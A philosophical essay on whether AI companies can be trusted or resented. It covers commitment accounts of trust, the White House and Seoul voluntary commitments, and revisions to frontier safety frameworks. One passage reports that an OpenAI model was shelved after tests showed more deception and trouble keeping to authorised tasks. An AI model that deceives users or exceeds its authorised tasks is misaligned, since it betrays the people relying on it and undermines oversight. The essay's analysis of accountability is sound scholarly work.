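We can direct some of these reactions at individuals. When an organisation publishes a misleading report, we can resent the people who helped to produce it and those who founded the organisation or were supposed to oversee it, even if we don't know who they are. You resent whoever wrote graffiti on your front door, though you wouldn't resent the wind for blowing litter into your garden. Hawley considers the harder case of a propaganda outfit whose staff do their jobs well precisely when the public is misled. We can still resent the people who set it up and keep it going. Where no individual is to blame,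 she thinks we can reasonably be angry about living in a society whose important institutions are unreliable.

Her conclusions are more cautious than some of her critics suggest. She claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to those who think we need the distinction, and her answer to whether we need it is a "tentative" no. She says that her argument doesn't rule out good accounts of trust and of group agency that together imply that groups can be trustworthy. She also says much less about what groups do than about what they say.

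One of her arguments works better for governments than for AI developers. She thinks we need the idea of trustworthiness for individuals because nobody has a general duty to be reliable. I can't require you to read everything I publish, and if you don't, you are unreliable in that respect but not untrustworthy. Trustworthiness concerns only the matters in which people owe it to others to be reliable. She thinks we don't need the idea for institutions, because we can require them to be reliable in whatever matters to us, "or at least we can require this of our public institutions". But an AI developer is not a public institution. Unless the law requires it, a developer has no general duty to hold back a model to reassure the public. If the company in our example owed the public a delay until its model had passed, that was because it had promised one. So for private companies we seem to need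 something like the distinction between reliability and trustworthiness, to separate what a company happens to do regularly from what it owes to others.

Bennett disagrees with Hawley about trust but thinks she may be right about resentment, and he offers two arguments for her view of it. One comes from the philosophers who deny that companies are morally responsible. They say that when we resent someone, we want him to recognise what he did by feeling some of the pain he caused. A company can't feel anything, so it can't respond in the way we want.

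The other argument is that people who resent something take it personally, and large companies seldom mean anything personal by what they do. Bennett's example is the Deepwater Horizon disaster, in which BP's negligence killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP may have been incompetent, internally dysfunctional, or cutting corners for profit, but none of these was a personal slight to the people who were angry at it.

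This second argument seems weak. Strawson said we resent indifference as well as malevolence, and indifference needn't be aimed at anyone in particular. A driver who races past a school has nothing against the children and may not know any of them, but their parents can reasonably resent him. A company that cuts corners on safety to save money shows much the same indifference to the people it puts at risk.

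### Guilt without feeling

The argument about feelings is harder to answer. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, try to answer it by examining what guilt does. Guilt keeps a person's attention on what she did wrong. It also moves her directly to make amends and change her ways, without her calculating that an apology would help her reputation. Björnsson and Hess argue that a company can have something with the same effects, which they call a moral equivalent of guilt.

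Björnsson and Hess first claim that a company can have aims and beliefs that differ from those of its members. Their invented example is Acme, a chemicals firm committed to making a profit and, less firmly, to protecting the environment. Acme's directors may all be keen environmentalists. But when they vote on a new product, they are supposed to reason from the company's priorities, so they may approve a dirtier process than any of them would have chosen personally. The staff then carry out the plan whether or not they agree with it. Björnsson and Hess say that the plan is Acme's because Acme's priorities explain it.

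Suppose a rival then accuses Acme of polluting a river. Acme investigates, and the board votes to accept responsibility. It reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and starts the long and expensive work of assessing the damage before cleaning it up. Perhaps nobody at Acme feels guilty, and some of the staff may think the accusation is false or the harm trivial. But if the company does these things because its settled policy is to put right any harm it causes, even at some cost, Björnsson and Hess think it has reacted with guilt in the sense that matters for moral responsibility. They deny that guilt has to hurt. They suggest that the pain matters because it disrupts a person's life and she wants to avoid it, and that a company that has to change its values will also go through disruptive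 conflict it would rather avoid.

They argue only that if companies can have their own beliefs and aims, then companies can also have equivalents of guilt and indignation. This won't persuade someone who thinks that "Acme believes" is just shorthand for facts about Acme's staff. They also acknowledge that some readers may take their conclusion as a reason to reject this whole way of thinking about moral agency.

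I think they are right that feeling isn't essential, because the argument depends on what "regard" means. If it means a feeling of concern, companies have no regard for anyone, but it becomes doubtful that resentment is always about regard. Tenants resent a landlord who ignores a gas leak because he gave no weight to their safety, and it hardly matters whether he felt any concern as he threw their letters away. If regard means giving weight to people's interests when deciding what to do, resentment may well depend on it, but companies can show it. A developer's release procedure may require staff to consider the risk to strangers, or it may leave that risk out.

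Someone could reply that the landlord, unlike Acme, can feel remorse, and that his tenants want him to. People who resent someone they know may often want that. But the neighbours of a polluted river mostly want Acme to admit what it did and clean up, and it can do both.

It is much harder to tell whether a real company has reacted in this way, because a firm that feared only fines and bad publicity would also have hired the consultant and given money to environmental causes. We would need a case where the company put something right at its own expense when it could have got away with doing nothing. An AI developer would provide good evidence if it discovered that it had tested the wrong version of its model and announced this before anyone else found out. But Björnsson and Hess need only show that companies *can* react with guilt, because we also resent people who can feel guilty but don't.

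### Anger at the banks

People do seem to think companies can deserve anger. In *Empirical and Philosophical Reflections on Trust*, Pouryousefi and Tallant (2022) use research on the 2008 financial crisis to argue that Hawley's view is a poor match for people's attitudes.

In 2008, Sapienza and Zingales asked a representative sample of 1,034 American households how much they trusted banks, bankers and others, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average was 2.95 for banks and 2.60 for bankers. Pouryousefi and Tallant argue that if trusting banks only meant trusting bankers, the two scores should have been about the same.

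This counts less against Hawley than they suppose, because she allows that we can rely on an organisation as well as trust the people in it. A customer might well expect her bank to return her savings even if she thinks bankers are dishonest. Sapienza and Zingales also measured what Hawley would call reliance, since they took trust to be the expectation that others will act in ways that help us, or at least don't harm us, whether or not we can monitor them.

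Pouryousefi and Tallant anticipate this reply, and find signs of resentment in a British survey of 1,066 people by Kottasz and R. Bennett (not the philosopher), who asked how far people agreed with four statements about the banks' behaviour in the crisis. One was "I feel like screaming at someone or banging on an object". The combined score for anger was 3.67 out of 5. None of the statements mentioned individual bankers. Pouryousefi and Tallant also cite interviews that Olivia Nicol conducted with 33 bankers. When she asked who was responsible for the crisis, they most often said "banks", and they couldn't say exactly where in the banks the responsibility lay. Pouryousefi and Tallant admit that bankers would be likely to say this.

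There is fairly good evidence that people get angry at banks and hold them responsible. It is less clear that they would still blame a bank if asked to distinguish it from its executives, since the British researchers didn't ask them to choose. But Hawley had already granted that people have these feelings. She asked whether the feelings are fitting, and a survey can't settle that. Pouryousefi and Tallant concede this, and give the example of a child who has been tricked into believing that her blackboard talks to her. If the blackboard misled her, she would feel betrayed, and her trust and anger would be real but not justified.

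They answer that philosophers should still take notice when so many people apparently think their anger is appropriate. That is reasonable, and it makes Hawley's view somewhat harder to accept, because she has to say that a great many people are mistaken about whom to be angry with. They also suggest, more speculatively, that lasting institutions with their own norms and values may be open to trust in a way that looser groups are not, such as a few people who get together to push a boulder up a hill. An AI developer is clearly an institution of this kind.

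### Friends and services

The security expert Bruce Schneier reaches a conclusion like Hawley's with a shorter argument. In a talk on AI and trust published on Schneier on Security, he distinguishes interpersonal trust, which we have in friends because we know their intentions, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably. You depend on a friend's character when you ask them to take a parcel across town, but mostly on laws and technology when you pay the post office to do it. Schneier calls treating a company as a friend a category error, because companies "are not capable of having that kind of relationship". He says they encourage the mistake with mascots and chatty social media accounts because they profit from it.

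Schneier expects AI to make the mistake more common. A chatbot talks like a person, so its users will tend to think of it as a friend and forget about the company behind it. He wants governments to supply the social trust, as they already do when they enforce contracts and inspect restaurants. In a 2025 version of the talk, he says the rules should bind the people and companies who control AI, because regulating the AI itself would repeat the category error.

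This is good advice for users, but it doesn't show that companies can't be trusted in the philosophers' sense. Most of the people we trust aren't our friends. If a stranger on a train promises to watch my suitcase and then wanders off, I can resent her for breaking her promise, even though I knew nothing about her intentions and never thought we had a relationship. The company in our example also made a promise. Schneier also says that companies are "precisely as immoral as they can get away with". If that is true, it is an excellent reason not to trust them, but it also implies that companies, unlike clocks and shelves, can be judged morally.

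Joanna Bryson and Mark Ryan have both argued against trusting AI systems, which is different from arguing against trusting companies. Ryan reasons that an AI system has no emotions and that we can't hold it responsible for what it does. He also worries that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. A company has no emotions either, but courts regularly hold companies responsible, so one can accept Ryan's view of machines and still think that their makers can betray us.

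### Trusting a rope

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen rejects the argument's underlying assumption that betrayal always involves someone's regard for us. Climbers talk about trusting their ropes, and earthquake survivors have said that the ground betrayed them. Nguyen thinks such remarks describe a real kind of trust, though most philosophers would call them a loose way of speaking. To trust in this sense is to rely on something without questioning whether it will do its job.

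He illustrates this with a car accident in which another driver lost control and hit him head-on. Afterwards, his opinion of the average driver hadn't changed, and he still had to rely on other drivers whenever he went out, but he was constantly suspicious of them. He describes this as having lost his trust. On his account, we trust something when we are disposed not to ask whether it will work and resist asking without a serious reason, and we distrust it when we keep checking it. We need this kind of trust because we don't have the time or attention to check everything. *Hinge trust* (Coliva, 2025) similarly describes a basic trust in objects and our surroundings, as well as in people, that comes before any justified belief about them.

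Nguyen argues that we can feel betrayed by the things we trust because we absorb them into our own thinking and acting. When my memory starts to fail, I feel betrayed because it has stopped working as a part of me, even though it never owed me anything. A phone or a search engine can become part of someone in much the same way.

This account makes it easy to trust a company, but it doesn't give the public the moral complaint they want. Nguyen offers it as a description of one kind of trust among others, and says he isn't trying to show that objects deserve moral criticism. He says that if the people who manufacture Apple's laptops let him down, he might be furious "but not betrayed", because they are too distant from him. By this standard, someone who used a chatbot all day might feel betrayed by the chatbot, but would be unlikely to feel betrayed by the company's testing department.

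The account is also wrong about who has grounds to complain. A journalist might have doubted the September announcement from the start and kept asking the company for the test results. She would never have had an unquestioning attitude, so in Nguyen's sense she would never have trusted the company. But if the announcement was false, the company misled her as much as it misled people who believed it.

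### Whom to be angry with

Suppose this journalist discovers in November that the company had tested an older, weaker version of the model than the one it released. If the head of testing switched the versions because he knew the new one would fail, and the chief executive knew this when approving the announcement, Hawley's view fits this case well. People can resent both of them, even before learning their names.

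But it may have happened in a more ordinary way. An engineer tested the August version of the model because the final one wasn't ready, and said so in her report. A manager summarised the report for his superiors and shortened "the August version passed" to "the model passed". The press office copied this into the announcement, and the chief executive believed it. The manager was careless and the chief executive should have asked more questions, but nobody lied. We could resent each of them a little, but that wouldn't capture the public's complaint that the company promised to test the model before releasing it and didn't. Hawley would add that we can be angry about living in a society that lets AI companies announce their own results. But we could be angry about that even if this company had kept its promise.

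A defender of Hawley could say that the public doesn't need to resent the company to get what it wants. The company ought to correct its announcement, withdraw the model and test it properly, and a government can make it do these things without anyone feeling betrayed. That seems right, but a defender who says this concedes that the company owes the public something because of what it promised. Nobody thinks a collapsed shelf owes us a new vase, so a company that breaks its promise differs morally from an object that fails, even if resentment turns out not to be a fitting response to companies. Bennett distinguishes trust from reliance without using resentment. He says he could be happy to rely on drug companies to develop a vaccine quickly for the sake of profit, and still not trust them. He explains the difference by the commitments we think an organisation has.

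Who people are angry at also matters in practice. If they blame only the company, its executives can avoid responsibility, much as the bankers in Nicol's interviews attributed the crisis to "banks". But the company can dismiss the manager who shortened the report and keep the procedure that let him do it if people blame only individuals.

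## Trusting an organisation to keep its commitments

People who disagree about whether a company can deserve resentment may still agree that it made a promise and broke it. Several philosophers have based accounts of trust in organisations on commitments like this. They start from Katherine Hawley's theory of trust, although she designed it for individuals and doubted that we need anything like it for groups.

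### Trust as counting on a commitment

Hawley's *Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* (2014) introduced the commitment account of trust. On this view, trusting someone to do something means believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work because he is bad at judging quantities. If I plan to eat what he leaves, I am relying on him but not trusting him, because he never committed to feeding me. If he finishes it himself, I have no complaint, but I would if he had promised to bring me lunch.

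Hawley wanted her theory to explain distrust as well, which is more than a lack of trust. To distrust someone is to believe that she has a commitment but not rely on her to meet it. I don't rely on my neighbours to pay my rent, but I don't distrust them, because they never committed to paying it.

Unlike Baier and Hardin, Hawley doesn't think it matters why people do what they are committed to doing. People can also acquire commitments without making a promise, through their roles and through expectations they have let others form. Kirby, Kirton and Crean (2018), in *Do corporations have a duty to be trustworthy?*, apply this idea to companies. They argue that when Facebook invited people to store personal data on its servers, it took on a commitment to protect their privacy, even if its terms and conditions allowed it to share the data.

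They also distinguish commitments from aims and predictions. A commitment gives a company a reason to act that overrides its other reasons, including profit. The people to whom the company owes it can demand that the company keep it, and can ask for compensation or at least an apology if it doesn't. "We want to be the most careful company in the industry" is an aim, and a company that fell short of it would not owe anyone an apology. The release promise, to hold a model back until it passes two named tests, is a commitment.

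Bennett accepts much of Hawley's account but thinks she was wrong to leave out motives. Suppose a friend promises to meet me in the pub, forgets, and turns up anyway because she also promised to meet someone else there. She has done what she promised, but I shouldn't take this as evidence that I can trust her. He concludes that when we trust people, we are confident that their commitment will move them to act. In the version of the release promise with a government inspector in the building, the company did what it had promised, but the public learned very little about how committed it was.

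He also thinks people can be committed to a value without owing it to anyone. I may trust a colleague to do an excellent job, not just what her contract requires, because I know she cares about the work. If she turns out to care less than I hoped, she has let me down but not betrayed me. AI developers profess many values, and people who trust a company because it seems to care about safety may be right about it. But if they are wrong, they have a weaker complaint than people it made a promise to.

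### How a company can have a commitment

Bennett thinks that trusting someone means being confident in her values and her ability to act on them. If my colleague wants a promotion, I could predict that she will work hard. But to trust her, on this view, I must be confident that she thinks the work is important, understands what doing it well involves, and is capable of it. Relying on someone doesn't require this confidence. Kant's neighbours could have gone on setting their clocks by his routine even if they had learned that it was a pathological compulsion.

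Bennett argues that organisations can meet the requirements for this confidence, whether or not they have minds. First, an organisation must be able to take on commitments, as it does whenever it signs a contract. A firm that runs a factory also takes on the legal limits on pollution just by choosing to operate there. Second, an organisation must be able to keep its commitments, by understanding what they involve, finding out about its circumstances and acting accordingly. An employer that says it is committed to fair wages needs someone to work out what fair wages are and someone with the power to change the payroll. Third, an organisation must be able to respond to reasons that other people give it. Members of a trade union trust it to find a workable strategy, but they also argue with it and point out what it has missed.

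A company can easily have the ability to make promises without the ability to keep them or to respond to reasons. In the case where a manager shortened "the August version passed" to "the model passed", the company could make a promise but couldn't keep it, because it had no dependable way of getting an accurate test result to the person who decided on the release. If the engineer had objected to the announcement and nobody had been obliged to answer her, the company would also have been bad at responding to reasons.

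Bennett concludes that judgements about a group don't always reduce to judgements about its members, and this seems right. I can be confident in an institution after all its staff have changed, or without knowing anything about them. I can also believe that everyone in an organisation is honest and capable, and still expect them to fail because of its bureaucracy. So someone deciding whether to trust an AI developer should study its procedures as well as its chief executive's character.

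These abilities only make a company something we can trust or distrust, so the standard is not too low even though any firm can sign a contract. A firm that breaks every contract it signs still has the ability to take on commitments, which is why we can distrust it.

### Why "unreliable" can be too weak a word

Fricker (2023), in *Diagnosing Institutionalized 'Distrustworthiness'*, argues against Hawley that calling some institutions merely unreliable does not properly explain them. Her example is the Reid Technique, an interrogation method common among American police and associated with false confessions. Interrogators confront a suspect with his supposed guilt, then offer him excuses that make it easier to confess. The public depends on the police to find out who committed a crime, and the police are committed to doing so fairly. On Fricker's view, police who use the technique betray both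 that dependence and that commitment. Calling them an unreliable source of true confessions, as we might call a faulty breathalyser unreliable, leaves out the betrayal. Because the technique is standard practice, an officer can take part in the betrayal simply by following his training.

Hawley could answer that a full explanation of why the police are unreliable would mention the technique, and that a government could then ban the technique without mentioning trust. That is true, but the explanation would still leave out that the police owed the suspect something better.

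The distinction can also affect the remedy. Kirby and colleagues discuss the scandal over LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate based on what banks reported they would pay to borrow from each other. Employees who submitted the figures colluded with traders who profited from false ones. Senior managers hadn't ordered this, but they had designed the internal checks that made it possible. Teaching the employees to estimate interest rates more accurately would not have helped. Similarly, suppose two AI developers are equally unreliable, and each declares one in ten of its dangerous models safe. One has poor tests, while the other has good tests but pays its testers a bonus if the model is released on time. Better tests would help only the first developer.

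Clark (2024) argues in *The Foundations of Corporate Trustworthiness* that a company's obligations to people who rely on it come from offering its own reliability as a reason for them to act. If I advise you to take an umbrella because it is going to rain, I have no control over the reason I give you. If I advise you to leave your car at home because I will drive you, the reason is my own reliability. I can control that, so I have an obligation to make sure it is a good reason. For Clark, a trustworthy agent recognises such obligations, gives them proper weight and acts on them.

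In his model, an organisation consists of people who have made each other an offer of this kind. Each commits to following a shared way of making decisions, including its roles and procedures, which they can do only together. The organisation can then act for its own reasons and invite outsiders to rely on it. A business is an organisation that needs a financial surplus to survive and distributes that surplus to its members.

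Clark thinks this makes it hard for businesses to be trustworthy, because they will often put money ahead of the people they have invited to rely on them. He sees no reason in principle why they must. But to be trustworthy, they would have to take other people's reliance much more seriously and make that change difficult to undo, and their investors would have to accept it. He thinks some businesses probably are trustworthy, but probably not the large and powerful ones whose trustworthiness matters most. If we won't reform those, he says, regulators should stop basing their approach on trust.

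A company that promises nothing is a problem for all these accounts. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither published a safety framework nor signed the international pledge to do so. Neither company can have broken promises it never made, so it seems a developer could avoid distrust by making none. Kirby and colleagues accept an even odder result, that a mafia boss who openly says she won't obey the law could in theory be trustworthy, as long as she keeps whatever commitments she has.

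They don't think companies have a general duty to be trustworthy either, because people can usually take their business elsewhere. But they argue that a company acquires this duty in some circumstances, including when people have no choice about depending on it. Everyone who might suffer from a cyberattack carried out with a model they have never used is in that position. If the model's developer has made no commitments, these people can't accuse it of breaking its word, but they can complain that it owed them a commitment.

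### Four questions about a promise

Someone deciding whether to trust a developer to keep a promise can ask whether the promise is definite, who can change it, whether it would survive pressure and new leadership, and whether the developer would admit breaking it.

A promise is definite if people can tell what would break it. The release promise is definite because it names two tests and the company published the pass marks.

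The company's promise is weak because the company can change it. Normally only the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Thomas Hobbes observed that someone bound only to himself is not bound, because he can release himself whenever he likes. If the company can lower its pass mark in August, the promise it made in March was little more than a statement of what it intended at the time.

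Kirby and colleagues say that a trustworthy company has a "robust disposition" to fulfil its commitments, which partly means that it keeps them under pressure. They think this disposition depends on how the company is structured, resourced, motivated and rewarded. If a commitment depends on one executive's enthusiasm, the company may drop it when that executive leaves.

Not every breach of a commitment counts against a company. The company may have a justification, such as a war or a new law, that made it right to break the commitment. Or it may have an excuse, such as having been deceived, which means the breach was wrong but not its fault. Kirby and colleagues say a conflict with another commitment is rarely a justification or an excuse, because part of making a commitment is ensuring that you can keep it. If a company says nothing about a breach, outsiders can't judge whether it had a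 good reason.

### What developers promised and what they did

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Some were too vague to break. For example, the companies promised to "invest in" safeguards for the weights of their unreleased models, and almost any spending on security would meet that commitment. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief would need them to copy the model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Some of them may have protected their weights well without disclosing it, but the public could not tell whether they had kept the promise.

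Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives voluntary commitments by AI companies the lowest possible rating for accountability. Officials and executives negotiated the White House commitments without public deliberation, and the companies judge whether they are meeting their own standards. But Rost grants that the companies have invested more in safety than any law required.

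OpenAI also made a much more definite promise in July 2023. It announced a four-year project, called superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and promised the project a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In 2024 the senior researchers leading the project left, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Rost points out that this triggered no accountability mechanism.

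At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies pledged to publish safety frameworks. Anyone can check whether a company has published one, so this pledge was easy to score. Stelling and colleagues found that twelve companies had kept it and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

They then marked the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34 per cent and OpenAI 33, the median was 18, and Cohere came last with 8. The standard was deliberately high, and a low mark doesn't mean a company broke a promise. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most of the companies could have promised much more.

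The details affect how far anyone could hold these companies to their word. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider", which most companies used for serious steps like pausing development. No company scored as much as 25 per cent for stating, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept. Most scored reasonably well for describing how they would decide whether to go ahead with a model, but executives usually made the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another senior officer made it. OpenAI's leadership could accept any remaining risk, although a board committee could review the decision and the board could reverse it.

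Companies were better at listening to their own staff than to outsiders. Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent for giving employees ways to report breaches, including anonymously. SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped to write G42's framework. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside testers write their reports without interference.

These scores are based on what the frameworks say, and a company can write a good framework and ignore it. xAI committed in its framework to sharing its evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. Its draft framework of February 2025 had set thresholds for dangerous abilities. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and that the final framework, published in August, left the thresholds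 out.

xAI weakened other undertakings between the two versions. In February it committed itself to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it might show approved outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made similar changes. One of its thresholds had concerned AI that could greatly speed up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new version dropped the figure and referred only to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues allow that such changes may reflect what a company has learned, or may affect only what it publishes and not what it does. But neither company clearly explained its changes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was learning or backing out.

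### Changing a promise in the open

Anthropic has also revised its framework. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model covered by its security standard, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to protect its models' weights from theft by staff with sophisticated access to its systems. Rost reports that outside observers thought the revision weakened several commitments, and that no outside body could object to it, demand a justification or impose a penalty.

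The change in February 2026 was much bigger. Anthropic had described its framework as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version removed the company's commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

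A defender of Anthropic can say that this was not a breach. The company had always treated the framework as something its board could amend, and the May 2025 version already allowed it to consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Nobody has shown that Anthropic was obliged to pause in February and refused. If I promise to drive you to the airport on Friday unless my brother needs the car, and I tell you on Tuesday that he does, I haven't broken my promise.

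But if those were the terms, Anthropic had offered less than many people thought. It had promised either to pause or to say publicly that it no longer would. Advance notice is useful to people who can make other plans. A government can pass a law, but is unlikely to do so within days, and a member of the public can do almost nothing.

Some people may also have acted on the old promise in ways they can't reverse. Common-law courts address a related problem through the doctrine of estoppel. Kirby and colleagues give the example of a property company that leads a tenant to expect lower rent during building work. If the tenant reasonably spends the money elsewhere, a court may prevent the company from claiming the full rent, even though it never promised a discount. An engineer who took a job at Anthropic because of its commitment to pause would have a similar moral complaint, whatever the framework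 said about amendments. So would a legislator who had voted against regulation because AI companies seemed to be restraining themselves.

The company's reasons might still justify the change. If pausing alone would make the public less safe, the public has no interest in holding Anthropic to its promise, and would presumably release the company from it if it could. But Anthropic judged this for itself, and the answer it reached was also the profitable one. It also already had competitors when it made the commitment, and a promise to pause unilaterally is a promise to pause even if they don't.

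Anthropic explained itself better than xAI and Google DeepMind did. Alfano and Huijts argue in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance* that being open about one's reasoning, and not just one's decisions, is a way to signal trustworthiness, because it shows others which reasons one finds compelling. Anthropic's explanation showed that it found its competitors' behaviour more compelling than its earlier commitment. Whether or not that is to Anthropic's credit, it is useful to know before relying on the company's next promise.

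In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), its signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than a thousand signatures within a week.

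On the commitment account, only part of this criticism is an accusation of untrustworthiness. Racing to build something you have called dangerous may be reckless or hypocritical, but it doesn't break a promise unless you promised not to race. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably didn't all object to the same thing. The number of signatures shows that many people have lost confidence in Anthropic, but whether it broke its word depends on what it said and what people could reasonably take it to mean.

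### What good conduct shows when it was cheap

Developers have also held back releases over safety concerns, which critics said they would never do. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

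This is the sort of conduct the release promise calls for, and it suggests that OpenAI's procedures can stop a model from being released. How much we can infer about the company's motives depends on what an entirely selfish company would have done. Suppose you think a developer is equally likely to be committed to safety or to care only about profit, and that a committed developer would hold back a model like this nine times out of ten. If a selfish one would do so only one time in ten, seeing the model held back should raise your confidence that the developer is committed from 50 to 90 per cent. If a selfish one would do so six times in ten, your confidence should rise only to 60 per cent, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

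The true figure for GPT-6.1 Astra may be nearer six than one. Customers who let an AI system work in their accounts and files don't want it to deceive them or exceed its instructions, so a purely commercial company would have had reason to fix those faults first. The delay was also fairly short. Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #195* that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A model that was honest and obedient but gave real help to someone making a biological weapon would be a better test, since most customers would never notice the fault.

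Anthropic's case is harder to interpret. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

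That estimate is of the delay's benefit, not its cost to the company. Six weeks could be expensive for a business with close competitors even if the world gained only a weekend. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to delay. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and more than a thousand people had just signed a statement calling it unsafe.

The delay also fits awkwardly with Anthropic's decision in February to withdraw its commitment to pause unilaterally. The company had argued that stopping alone could do harm, yet nine months later it delayed a training run on its own. The two can be consistent, since a six-week delay with research continuing is far from a full stop. But Anthropic had not promised the delay, so it didn't keep a commitment by making it. People who expect it to do the same next time are predicting what it will do, and if they are wrong, Anthropic won't have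 broken a commitment.

Amodei announced something more definite, that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. The company called this an experiment, which leaves it free to stop. Keeping to the wait when a competitor has just overtaken it would be much better evidence of commitment than keeping to it when Anthropic is ahead. Kirby and colleagues argue that a company reveals little by keeping a commitment that the law would have enforced anyway, and more by keeping one that nobody could enforce. Nobody outside Anthropic can enforce the 14-day wait, but outsiders also can't check whether the company is keeping to it.

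## Impersonal trust: how societies control agents whom nobody knows

People relied on promises they could neither check nor enforce long before AI developers made them. A depositor can't watch what her bank does with her savings, and a patient in an emergency room can't judge the surgeon. In *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, Shapiro (1987) asked how societies keep such strangers honest and how those methods go wrong.

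She describes these relationships in terms that economists also use. An agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. In her later essay *Agency Theory* (2005), she finds it curious that sociologists had made so little room for such a sociological idea. She defines trust as a relationship in which principals hand over resources, authority or responsibility for some uncertain future return, "for whatever reason or state of mind". Baier, Hardin and Hawley all ask what a trustor has to think or expect, whereas Shapiro describes an arrangement. By her definition, a depositor who is suspicious of her bank still trusts it while she leaves her money there, though most philosophers would call that reliance.

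### Four ways to protect yourself

People depend on agents partly because nobody can do everything. Few of us can diagnose our own illnesses or test a lift before stepping into it. We also depend on agents when the facts are distant or secret. Investors accept an auditor's word because a company that opened its books to everyone would reveal its trade secrets to competitors. AI developers can say the same about publishing their safety tests, and can add that a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon might help someone build one. People also commit to some arrangements, such as pensions, long before they learn what they will get.

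The same circumstances make cheating easy, because agents control property that isn't theirs and report facts that nobody else can verify. Shapiro objects to treating an opportunity for abuse as if it were abuse, and leaves it as a puzzle why agents so rarely take these opportunities.

Some principals avoid agents by keeping their money at home, or by learning enough medicine or mechanics to need fewer experts. This is burdensome, and anyone who avoided agents entirely could do very little. Avoiding AI may not even be possible. Knowles and Richards (2021) point out in *The Sanction of Authority* that members of the public are mostly "subject to AI" rather than users of it. For example, someone who has never used a chatbot can't stop her bank from using a language model.

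Others spread their risk, as banks do when they sell some of their loans to pension funds and insurers. But the buyers are further from the borrowers and worse at judging them, and the bank has less reason to lend carefully if someone else will bear the loss. Shapiro wrote this two decades before the 2008 crisis, which was partly caused by losses on mortgages that lenders had sold on in this way. A firm that buys models from two AI developers is protected if either one fails, but it now depends on both companies' testing, and it gains nothing if both leave out the same test.

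Granovetter (1985), in *Economic Action and Social Structure*, explains why most people would rather deal with agents they know. Information from your own past dealings is easy to get, detailed and known to be accurate. The other person also wants your future business, as in Hardin's account, and over time the two of you come to expect honesty from each other. Shapiro agrees that people prefer this, but says it tends to be unavailable where agents are most useful, which is in bridging distances and pooling the money of strangers. A customer may know and like her banker, but he usually represents a huge corporation that may merge or change its management. Shapiro calls such relationships a "personalized smokescreen". The term fits a chatbot that remembers its user's name even better than it fits the banker.

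That leaves contracts, which tell the agent what to do. Nobody can write one for every agent she depends on in a day, from the plant that purifies her water to the company that makes her sleeping pills. Many people hire an expert because they don't know what to ask for. An agent may also serve thousands of principals who want different things, so in practice the agent writes the terms, as AI developers do. And a contract is little use to someone who can't find out whether the agent kept it, as when an executor carries out a dead person's will.

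### Who is a principal?

Impersonal trust is what remains when principals lack these means of control. They depend on faceless, interchangeable agents with considerable power, and in Shapiro's words "can neither specify, scrutinize, evaluate, nor constrain their performance". She treats it as a matter of degree, and lists six conditions that can put a principal in this position:

1. The principal and the agent have no social ties.
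2. They deal with each other occasionally and not continuously.
3. The principal does this kind of business once, while the agent does it all the time.
4. The principal can't evaluate the agent's work, because she lacks access or expertise or has to wait years for the result.
5. The agent holds the principal's property, so walking away may not be an option.
6. Nobody can easily reverse what the agent provides, as with surgery.

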